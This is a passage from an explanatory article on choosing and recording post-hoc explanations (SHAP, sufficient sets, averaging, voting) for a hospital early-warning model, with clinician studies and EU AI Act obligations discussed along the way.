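Because the method puts aside each set it finds, it can miss sets that overlap. If the alert fired at 0.40 instead of 0.30, the minimal sufficient sets would be lactate with blood pressure and lactate with creatinine. The method would find the first pair, put lactate aside and miss the second. A doctor would then wrongly think the alert depended on the low blood pressure.

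Testing every group avoids this but is feasible only for small models, because even forty inputs form more than a trillion groups. However, only 10,700 of those groups have three inputs or fewer, and a clinician is unlikely to want larger ones, so software can usually test all the small groups.

For images, a tool called ReX looks for a region that is sufficient for the network's classification. *Causality in Explainable AI*, a post by the British healthcare AI research group CHAI, describes ReX's results for a network that recognises a type of brain cancer. In one scan, the region matched the tumour well. In another, which the network also classified correctly, the region was the patient's eyeball. Chockler and colleagues extended this approach to search for several sufficient regions in one image. If the tumour and the eyeball were both sufficient in the same scan, a heatmap of the tumour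 alone would be correct but would hide a serious fault.

A list of sufficient sets still depends on the reference, and it is useless if the reference is a patient with raised lactate, because the alert fires for that patient too. The list also leaves out the size of the risk, which is 0.80 for this patient but 0.30 for either set alone.

CHAI also warns that clinicians may wrongly assume that a feature the model used is a cause of the disease. Wording such as "enough to trigger the alert" would help because it describes the model, not the patient's illness.

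### Averaging explanations

A developer who has several candidates may be tempted to average them. An early paper on this, *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* by Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), looks for the explanation closest to all the candidates. If closeness means the sum of squared distances, the answer is the mean of each input's attributions. If it means the sum of absolute differences, the answer is the median. For the mean of m candidates, they prove that

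Error of the mean ≤ (error₁ + error₂ + … + errorₘ) / m

where each error is the distance from the best possible explanation. Bhatt and colleagues conclude that averaging does better than using one explanation alone, but the inequality promises less than that. The mean is no worse than a typical candidate, though it can be worse than the best one. If one candidate is exactly right and another is wrong by 0.20, their mean is wrong by 0.10.

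Averaging works well when the candidates differ only by chance. The two single-ordering SHAP runs gave lactate 0.50 and 0.20, and blood pressure 0.10 and 0.40. Each run is 0.21 away from the exact SHAP values, but the errors cancel, so the mean is exactly right. The median would be a poor choice here because each run gives lactate either 0.50 or 0.20, so the median of many runs would almost always be one of those values instead of the correct 0.35.

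The inequality also assumes that there is one best explanation. Candidates that use different references answer different questions, so each can be the best answer to its own question, and their mean doesn't answer any of those questions.

| Reference | Lactate | Blood pressure | Creatinine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abnormal finding | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Raised lactate only | 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
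| Mean of the two | 0.175 | 0.325 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The mean is the exact SHAP explanation for a reference population in which half the patients have no abnormal finding and half have raised lactate. If that describes the ward, the mean may be the best explanation to show. But a doctor who asks why this patient is at higher risk than a well one should see lactate first, and the mean ranks blood pressure well above it.

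Averages can also be harder to read. Bhatt and colleagues give an example with two inputs, in which one explanation assigns them −1 and 0 and the other assigns them 0 and 1. Each explanation gives weight to only one input, but their mean weights both equally, at −0.5 and 0.5. With forty laboratory values, averaging explanations that each give weight to a few different findings could produce a long list of small attributions.

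They also propose explaining a patient's prediction by averaging the SHAP values of the nearest neighbours in the training data, giving closer neighbours more weight. They compare this to a doctor's use of past cases. Averaging makes explanations change less from one patient to the next, but it can badly misdescribe the patient. Suppose the invented patient's neighbours are three people who each have two of the three findings. With the reference of no abnormal findings, the averaged attributions are 0.18 for lactate, 0.12 for blood pressure and 0.07 for creatinine. They add up to 0.37, only about half of the 0.70 they should total, because none of the neighbours has all three findings.

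### Voting on the ranking

Voting uses only the order of the findings. A Borda count, for example, gives a finding the most points for first place, fewer for second, and so on, then adds up its points over all the candidates. Xu, Anguita and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, tested when voting helps. They ran ten attribution methods on everyday photographs and on small medical images of blood cells, skin lesions and breast tissue, then used four voting rules to combine the ten rankings of image patches.

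These rules come with guarantees only if the rankings are scattered around one true ranking in a particular way:

P(π | π*) ∝ exp[−γ d(π, π*)]

Here π* is the true ranking, π is a candidate's ranking, d is the distance between them, and γ sets how quickly large errors become unlikely. The researchers compared voting with all ten explanations to voting with only a subset whose disagreements fitted this pattern. They then masked the 20 highest-ranked patches and measured how well the network still performed. Lower scores are better because they mean the masked patches mattered.

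| Combination | Skin lesions | Everyday photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Best single explanation | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| Simple average | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Borda count, all ten | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| Borda count, subset | 0.49 | 0.31 |

In these results, which are for one network (ResNet-18), the simple average was worse than the best single explanation on both sets of images, the full vote was about equal to it, and the filtered vote was better. However, on a related measure of whether the network's answers changed, where lower is again better, the best single explanation for the photographs scored 0.34 and the filtered votes scored 0.37 to 0.43. The filter also has to estimate the true ranking from the vote itself, so it can't detect an error that all the explanations share.

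The experiment combined different methods. Voting isn't guaranteed to work better for reruns of one method with new seeds, even though they share a single correct answer. In the single-ordering SHAP runs, blood pressure leads whenever lactate enters first, and lactate leads whenever blood pressure enters first, so a vote on the leading finding would split about evenly however many runs there were. A Borda count would put lactate ahead by 1.5 points to 1.25 per run, but only because blood pressure ties with creatinine for second place in half of the runs. Averaging the attributions gives lactate a clear lead of 0.35 to 0.25. For reruns of SHAP, a developer should therefore average the attributions before ranking the findings.

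### Working with a set of explanations

In *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026), Li proposes giving up the search for a single explanation. Any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong for some cases, and Li proves that the errors become visible if enough of those cases appear. Suppose an explanation works well on average but badly misdescribes the model's predictions for patients on dialysis. If the hospital opens a kidney unit, the explanation will fail much more often, even though the model may be as accurate as before.

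Li therefore suggests building a set of explanations that are about equally faithful and useful for prediction. Language models write the explanations, make predictions from them and revise the instructions for writing them until the prediction error stabilizes. Li tested the system on data about customers leaving a company, clicks on a live-streaming platform and patient survival, and reports that it predicted better than existing methods.

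Li's proposal helps less with choosing among SHAP or LIME runs than its title suggests. Li calls an explanation "faithful" if it matches the true relationship between inputs and outcomes in the data, but a clinician asking about an alert wants to know what the hospital's model used. The system also combines its set of explanations into one, which raises the same question about what the combined explanation describes. The useful part of the proposal is keeping a set of good explanations, which a developer can check for agreement on the point that matters to the clinician.

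### Showing how much the runs differ

The screen could show how much the runs differ instead of combining them. In the example where a quarter of the population has raised lactate, about 95 per cent of runs with 100 reference rows give lactate a value between 0.23 and 0.29, and blood pressure a value between 0.27 and 0.30. Blood pressure comes first in 85 per cent of the runs and lactate in 10 per cent, with ties in the rest, but because the ranges overlap, a doctor might assume that either finding is about equally likely to come first.

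Showing the share of runs avoids that mistake but can cause another. A doctor who reads "blood pressure: 85%" next to a risk score could easily take it for a probability about the patient. The figure mostly reflects how much computing the developer did, because using more reference rows per run pushes it towards 100% for the same patient and model.

If the runs use different settings, the share has no clear meaning. For example, lactate leads against three of the four single-patient references considered earlier, so a screen could show that it leads in 75 per cent of explanations. Adding two more references with raised lactate would reduce this to 50 per cent.

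The spread is more useful to the developer, who can use it to decide whether to keep sampling. For the clinician, it is usually simpler to show the conclusion drawn from it. For example, when two findings are too close for their order to matter, the screen can list them on one line as "lactate and low blood pressure, about equal", so the doctor knows to check both.

### Withholding a poor explanation

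Sometimes none of the candidates is good enough to show. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues, 2025) presents a system called REX (unrelated to the ReX used on brain scans) that withholds poor explanations. A second, simpler model gives each explanation a quality score based on its attributions, faithfulness and stability. If the score is below a threshold, the user sees neither the explanation nor the prediction, and a person makes the decision.

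They trained this second model on SHAP explanations labelled as good or poor. A good explanation had to be plausible and could not be among the least faithful 10 per cent or the least stable 10 per cent. They measured success by the area under the ROC curve, which here is the chance that the system scores a randomly chosen good explanation above a randomly chosen poor one. Guessing gives 0.5. REX scored 0.67 on synthetic breast cancer records and 0.77 on recordings of brain activity during sleep, compared with 0.90 to 0.99 on three non-medical datasets.

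The medical results were the weakest, and they didn't involve clinicians. The researchers simulated the plausibility judgements by comparing the explanations with clinical guidelines. They collected real ratings for 1,050 explanations, but these were for a model that predicts goals in football, and REX scored only 0.64.

On the sleep data, the model's confidence in its predictions scored 0.24 as a guide to explanation quality, which is worse than guessing. A hospital therefore can't assume that a confident prediction comes with a good explanation.

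A version of REX trained only on plausibility did almost as well as the full system on the sleep data (0.76 against 0.77). This calls for caution because selecting for plausibility can hide a fault in the model. A hospital that filters explanations this way should at least send the rejected ones to the developer.

Withholding the prediction along with the explanation is dangerous in an early-warning system. Stradiotti and colleagues assume that a person takes over when the system abstains. On a ward, though, staff who see no alert can't tell whether the system abstained or the patient is doing well, so they wouldn't know to take over. The invented patient has a risk of 0.80, and a defective explanation is not a good reason to hide that. The software should still send the alert, show the patient's abnormal results and state that no reliable explanation is available.

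### What clinicians have time to read

Every additional explanation takes time to read, and clinicians may not find even one worth the time. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026), participants rated whether different displays would speed up diagnosis. A box drawn around the abnormality scored 3.36 on average, no explanation 2.64 and a heatmap 2.06. These ratings are opinions, not measured times, but they suggest that showing three heatmaps instead of one would be unpopular.

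For *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany about a planned early-warning system for heart failure. All of them saw the same patient's prediction explained in three ways. SHAP gave a bar chart of seven laboratory values. A counterfactual table showed three sets of changed values that would lower the risk. Anchors gave a rule that two laboratory values were enough to put the patient in the high-risk group.

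Twelve of the 15 ranked SHAP first, mostly because they could read it quickly. Eight wanted more than one type of explanation, and one cardiologist suggested showing SHAP by default and the counterfactuals on a click. Haas and colleagues recommend such a layered display. It suits a ward because routine cases need only one screen, and a doctor who doubts the alert can look further.

In the interviews, six participants initially misread the three counterfactual scenarios as one patient's results over time. Two SHAP explanations side by side could cause the same confusion, because clinicians are used to seeing rows of laboratory values from successive days. A doctor might conclude that lactate mattered yesterday and blood pressure mattered today.

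An Anchors rule is similar to a sufficient set, so the reaction to Anchors is relevant here. Participants found the rule quick to read, but ten thought it too simple or said it added little to what they already knew. However, they saw only one rule, and a second might be more informative, particularly if it contains a finding the doctor had not connected with the alert.

Nobody in the study saw two explanations from the same method or made a clinical decision. The interviews are good evidence about how to arrange different kinds of explanation on a screen, but they can't show whether clinicians would benefit from seeing several SHAP runs.

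### Whether explanations improve diagnosis

Two recent trials measured diagnostic accuracy and seem to have found opposite results. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 153 primary care physicians to diagnose skin conditions from photographs. Without help, the physicians' first choice was right 11.5 per cent of the time. They then all saw an AI model's prediction and its confidence, and some also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar images or a written explanation from a large language model.

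Clinicians' accuracy rose by about 26 percentage points with the prediction alone and by about 18 with the written explanation. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, a summary from MIT's Institute for Medical Engineering and Science, reports that clinicians did best without an explanation, which is true of the averages. However, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from 21 points worse with the written explanation to 4 points better. The trial therefore doesn't establish that the written explanations reduced accuracy compared with the prediction alone, though it makes a large benefit from them unlikely.

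Physicians who read the written explanations were better at judging when they were right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI. This could matter on a ward, where a doctor who knows she might be wrong can ask a colleague.

The physicians mostly resisted wrong predictions, but members of the public did not. In a separate experiment, 623 people without medical training tried to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Wrong predictions lowered their accuracy by 21 points with a written explanation and by 15 points without one. Hospitals therefore have more reason to withhold doubtful explanations from patients than from doctors.

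In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 American radiologists each diagnose 20 cases. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's answer as a single diagnosis, as a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or as step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only the diagnosis.

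However, asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its answers. It was right in 80 per cent of cases when it reasoned and in 75 per cent when it gave only a diagnosis. When the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the advantage of showing the reasoning disappeared. Radiologists were right 94 per cent of the time with the reasoning, 96 per cent with the list of five and 90 per cent with the diagnosis alone. Another analysis, which adjusted for GPT-4's errors, still favoured the reasoning, so some of the benefit may be real.

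This difference probably explains part of the conflict between the trials. In the dermatology trial, a language model wrote reasons for a prediction that was already fixed, which is closer to what SHAP or LIME does for an alert. The radiology trial compared different ways of producing an answer as well as of explaining it.

The list of five diagnoses was the closest either trial came to showing several alternatives. When GPT-4's first choice was wrong, radiologists who saw the list still adopted that choice in 63 to 80 per cent of cases, compared with about 25 to 31 per cent in the other two AI groups. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so readers stop thinking of other possibilities. A list of sufficient sets could have the same effect. If the software searched only groups of three findings or fewer, the screen should make that clear.

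Neither trial showed anyone several explanations of the same prediction from one method. In the dermatology trial, the language model wrote each explanation once, and Xu, Hu and colleagues note that its randomness was hard to control for. Another run might have given the physicians different reasons for the same prediction, and the trial can't show whether that would have changed their diagnoses.

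Given this evidence, the main screen should be short. For the invented patient, it could show the risk, the three abnormal results and one SHAP explanation, labelled as a comparison with a patient whose results are normal. A doctor who wants to know what triggered the alert could click to see that raised lactate was enough, as was the combination of low blood pressure and raised creatinine. The comparison with other patients who have raised lactate should go on the screen where doctors decide whom to see first. The software can average separate SHAP runs, so they don't need to appear on any screen. If the explanation fails its faithfulness test, leaving it out seems unlikely to do much harm, since the physicians in the dermatology trial did at least as well with the prediction and confidence alone.

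## Fixing and recording the choice

A hospital that has calculated several explanations can show the one that suits it. Suppose the invented patient deteriorates after the alert, and the family asks whether staff overlooked the low blood pressure. If the reference is a patient with only low blood pressure, SHAP gives blood pressure an attribution of 0, and the hospital could show the family this explanation and say that blood pressure played no part in the alert. The family's expert could instead use a patient with only raised lactate as the reference, which gives blood pressure 0.40 and lactate 0. Both calculations are correct, and each explanation would pass a deletion test that used its own reference.

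If the hospital had decided to compare each patient with a patient whose results are normal, and had done so before the system went live, both sides would have had to start from the same explanation, in which blood pressure gets 0.25 and ranks second.

Choosing an explanation after seeing the candidates can distort the result even when everyone is honest. A developer who expects lactate to matter most may find the explanation that ranks lactate first the clearest, and only then think of good reasons for its reference. The reasons may be sound, but she might not have looked for them if that explanation had ranked blood pressure first.

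### When the provider and the recipient want different things

Bordt, Finck and colleagues argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) that attributions are unsuitable when the person giving the explanation and the person receiving it have opposing interests. Their main example is a bank that refuses a loan. The applicant might use the explanation to show discrimination, so the bank has an incentive to give one that is hard to contest.

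The bank can, without falsifying anything, choose the attribution method, the settings, the reference data and, to some extent, the model. In a toy example with two groups of people, changing SHAP's reference from one group to the whole population moved almost all of the attribution from one input to the other.

An outside examiner can reject explanations that have nothing to do with the model, but has no correct explanation to compare the rest with. The explanations may not even show whether the model has learnt anything. Bordt and colleagues trained one breast cancer classifier on real diagnoses and another on random labels. The first was 96 per cent accurate and the second 36 per cent, yet their SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart.

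They conclude that an examiner who can run the model should ignore the provider's explanations and test the model's decisions herself. For the invented patient, rerunning the model once with normal blood pressure lowers the predicted risk from 0.80 to 0.40. The family can then see that the model relied on blood pressure, but not whether staff overlooked it.

Fixing the reference in advance only partly answers this argument. It stops a bank from tailoring the explanation to one applicant, but the bank could still choose a reference that usually hides the influence of postcodes and apply it to everyone. An examiner therefore also needs to know which alternatives the bank considered and why it rejected them.

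Bordt and colleagues limit their argument to cases where the parties' interests are opposed, and they give medical decision support as an example of cooperation. A company that makes software for detecting skin cancer wants its explanations to help the doctors who use it. Bordt and colleagues also argue that people have more reason to explain correctly when they expect to deal with each other again, because a wrong explanation makes others trust them less. This reason is stronger for software that a ward uses every day than for a bank explaining a decision to a rejected applicant who may never return.

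Interests in medicine can still diverge, for example after a patient is harmed or while a supplier is trying to sell its system. People who share a goal may also choose differently. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* cites a study of 112 clinicians and developers in which the developers gave priority to interpreting the model and the clinicians to clinical plausibility. If each group chose after seeing the candidate explanations, they could easily pick different ones without anyone acting in bad faith.

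### How the range of model settings decided which genes were reported

Researchers sometimes don't realise they are making a choice. In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail (2026) studied models that distinguish tumours from normal tissue using the activity of 1,000 genes. In this kind of research, the highest-ranked genes are often the main finding.

Bensmail trained 10,000 logistic regression models by combining 100 ways of dividing the patients into training and test sets with 100 strengths of regularisation, which limits how large a model's weights can become. SHAP always gives the same explanation for a given model of this type, so any differences between the SHAP explanations came from the models. Because Bensmail refitted the model each time, the study doesn't show what happens when someone reruns an attribution method on a single model.

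The strongly and weakly regularised models differed in accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points on average, and their predictions agreed in 98.97 per cent of cases, but the genes ranked highest were different. The gene HMGCS2 was in the top 50 in 73 of the 100 divisions for the strongly regularised models and in none of them for the weakly regularised models.

Researchers often try a range of settings, average the explanations and report the top genes. Bensmail simulated 50 researchers who did this twice with the same patients, using one range centred on strong regularisation and another on weak. Twelve genes typical of the weakly regularised models appeared in no report from the strong range, and seven of the twelve genes typical of the strongly regularised models appeared in no report from the weak range. The average accuracy of the two ranges differed by 0.06 percentage points.

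The range also affected which genes the simulated researchers would study next. When each took the top ten from both reports, the two lists shared 6.8 genes on average. Excluding 25 genes that both kinds of model ranked highly, which a researcher might treat as already known, reduced the overlap to 2.4.

The study has one author, who has filed patent applications on the framework it uses, and the researchers were simulated. Bensmail also can't rule out that correlated genes substituted for one another, in which case the two lists might reflect much the same biology. Even so, someone reading only one of the reports couldn't know that the other was possible. Bensmail recommends reporting the range of settings and the discarded alternatives, which takes little extra work because the models already exist. A hospital with one fixed model can do the same for the explanation settings it tried.

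### A short record form

The developer can compare settings on past patients before fixing the choice, then write down the rule before the first live alert and apply it to every patient on the ward. If the rule turns out to be poor, the developer can change it for future patients and record the date and reason. Anyone can calculate another explanation after an incident, provided they label it as a later analysis.

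For the invented patient, the completed form could look like this.

| Entry | Invented patient |
|---|---|
| Question asked | Why is this patient at higher risk than one whose results are normal? |
| Reference | A patient with no abnormal findings, risk 0.10 |
| Other settings | Interventional SHAP, explaining the risk, with each finding as a separate input |
| Seeds and number of runs | No seed, because the software calculates all eight groups of findings; two runs as a check |
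| Spread of results | None: lactate 0.35, blood pressure 0.25 and creatinine 0.10 in both runs |
| Tests used | Returning the top finding to normal must lower the risk by at least 0.10 more than returning a randomly chosen finding to normal. Result: 0.50 against an average of 0.33, a pass |
| Selection rule | Use the reference that fits the question, calculate exactly, show the explanation only if it passes the test, and list findings less than 0.05 apart as equal |
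| Candidates discarded and why | Two single-ordering runs: too small a sample. Reference with raised lactate only: answers a different question. Reference population in which a quarter have raised lactate: doesn't fit the question, and would have given blood pressure 0.29 and lactate 0.26 |

The developer fills in the form's question, reference, settings, test and selection rule in advance, and the software can add each patient's results. The form must also include the date and the versions of the model and the software, since retraining the model can change the explanation.

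The last row is the most useful to a sceptical reader because it shows that another reasonable reference would have put blood pressure slightly ahead of lactate, though the selection rule would then have listed the two findings as equal. Without that row, a reader might think lactate ranks first whichever reference is used.

For a ward model with forty inputs, the software would probably have to sample. The developer should then choose the seeds in advance as well, for example 1 to 10, because a seed written down afterwards doesn't show how many others the developer tried. The developer should also record how often each finding ranked first across those seeds.

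### Comparison with a published checklist

*Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2025) presents a 14-item checklist for developing and evaluating explanations in clinical decision support. It covers much more than the record form, including bias, causal validity and whether clinicians can act on an explanation. Clinicians rate the explanation's relevance, coherence and actionability on four-point scales.

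| Record form | Closest item in CLIX-M |
|---|---|
| Question asked | Purpose of the explanations |
| Reference and other settings | Consistency, which includes sensitivity to design choices |
| Seeds, runs and spread | Confidence and consistency |
| Tests used | Correctness, plus the clinical ratings |
| Selection rule | None, except how to combine several methods |
| Candidates discarded | None |

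Some of these matches are loose. To measure confidence, Brankovic and colleagues suggest resampling the data or retraining the model, then calculating each input's importance across all patients. This wouldn't show how much one patient's explanation changes when the model stays the same. For correctness, they recommend comparing explanations with a ground truth where one exists, but a hospital's model rarely comes with known attributions. For images, they suggest measuring overlap with the expected region, which tests clinical plausibility.

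They also advise showing clinicians only inputs that are highly relevant and actionable. One of their examples is length of stay, which may indicate a higher risk but isn't something clinicians can act on. Leaving it out makes the screen more useful, but if it ranked first, clinicians would no longer see the input that most influenced the prediction. A hospital that follows this advice should record which inputs it hides.

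CLIX-M is provisional, and Brankovic and colleagues plan to develop it through a panel of experts. *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics* notes that CLIX-M still needs testing in clinical settings before anyone adopts it as a reporting standard. For now, a developer could use CLIX-M for the overall evaluation and attach the record form to show how they chose the explanation.

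### What the law requires

The transparency and oversight rules in Articles 13 and 14 of the EU's AI Act apply to high-risk systems and, as Barbosa and colleagues pointed out, leave the choice of explanation method open. An attribution might help a hospital interpret the output and understand the system's limitations, but the Act doesn't require one for each prediction. Bergomi and colleagues overstate the Act's requirements when they write that it will require any AI system in clinical practice to explain its reasoning to users.

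Writing about a draft of the EU's AI Act, Bordt and colleagues called it a "persistent myth" that EU law requires every AI decision to be explainable. Article 86 of the final Act does give individuals a right to an explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, this right covers decisions made with the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

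Medical devices are generally high-risk under Article 6(1) and Annex I of the Act rather than Annex III, so Article 86 doesn't cover a diagnostic device merely because it is high-risk. Annex III does include some health care uses, such as triage of emergency patients, and a hospital would need to check whether its early-warning system counts as one.

Even where Article 86 applies, it doesn't require a ranked list of inputs. According to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, the person can ask about the AI system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". A hospital might be able to answer by describing the alert, the doctor's examination and the reasons for the decision. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must also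 enable people to challenge decisions effectively. When explanations are used for that purpose, Bordt and colleagues expect the provider to choose one that is hard to contest.

The Act's rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that the later date applies to medical devices. The rules will cover high-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date only if their design later changes substantially, and the Regulation doesn't define what counts as substantial.

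The requirements for medical devices may also change before 2028. The amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu allows limits on specific requirements in Articles 9 to 15, which include transparency and oversight, where product law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to adopt further rules on this. A separate proposal, described in Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026), would make the medical device regulations the main framework.

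In 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Canadian and British regulators published guiding principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. The principles recommend telling users about a device's intended use, development and performance and, when available, the logic behind its output. They aren't binding and don't prescribe an attribution method. Barbosa and colleagues cite another review that found a similar gap in FDA rules.

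None of these texts says which explanation a hospital should show when one method produces several, or requires the hospital to keep a record of those it discarded.
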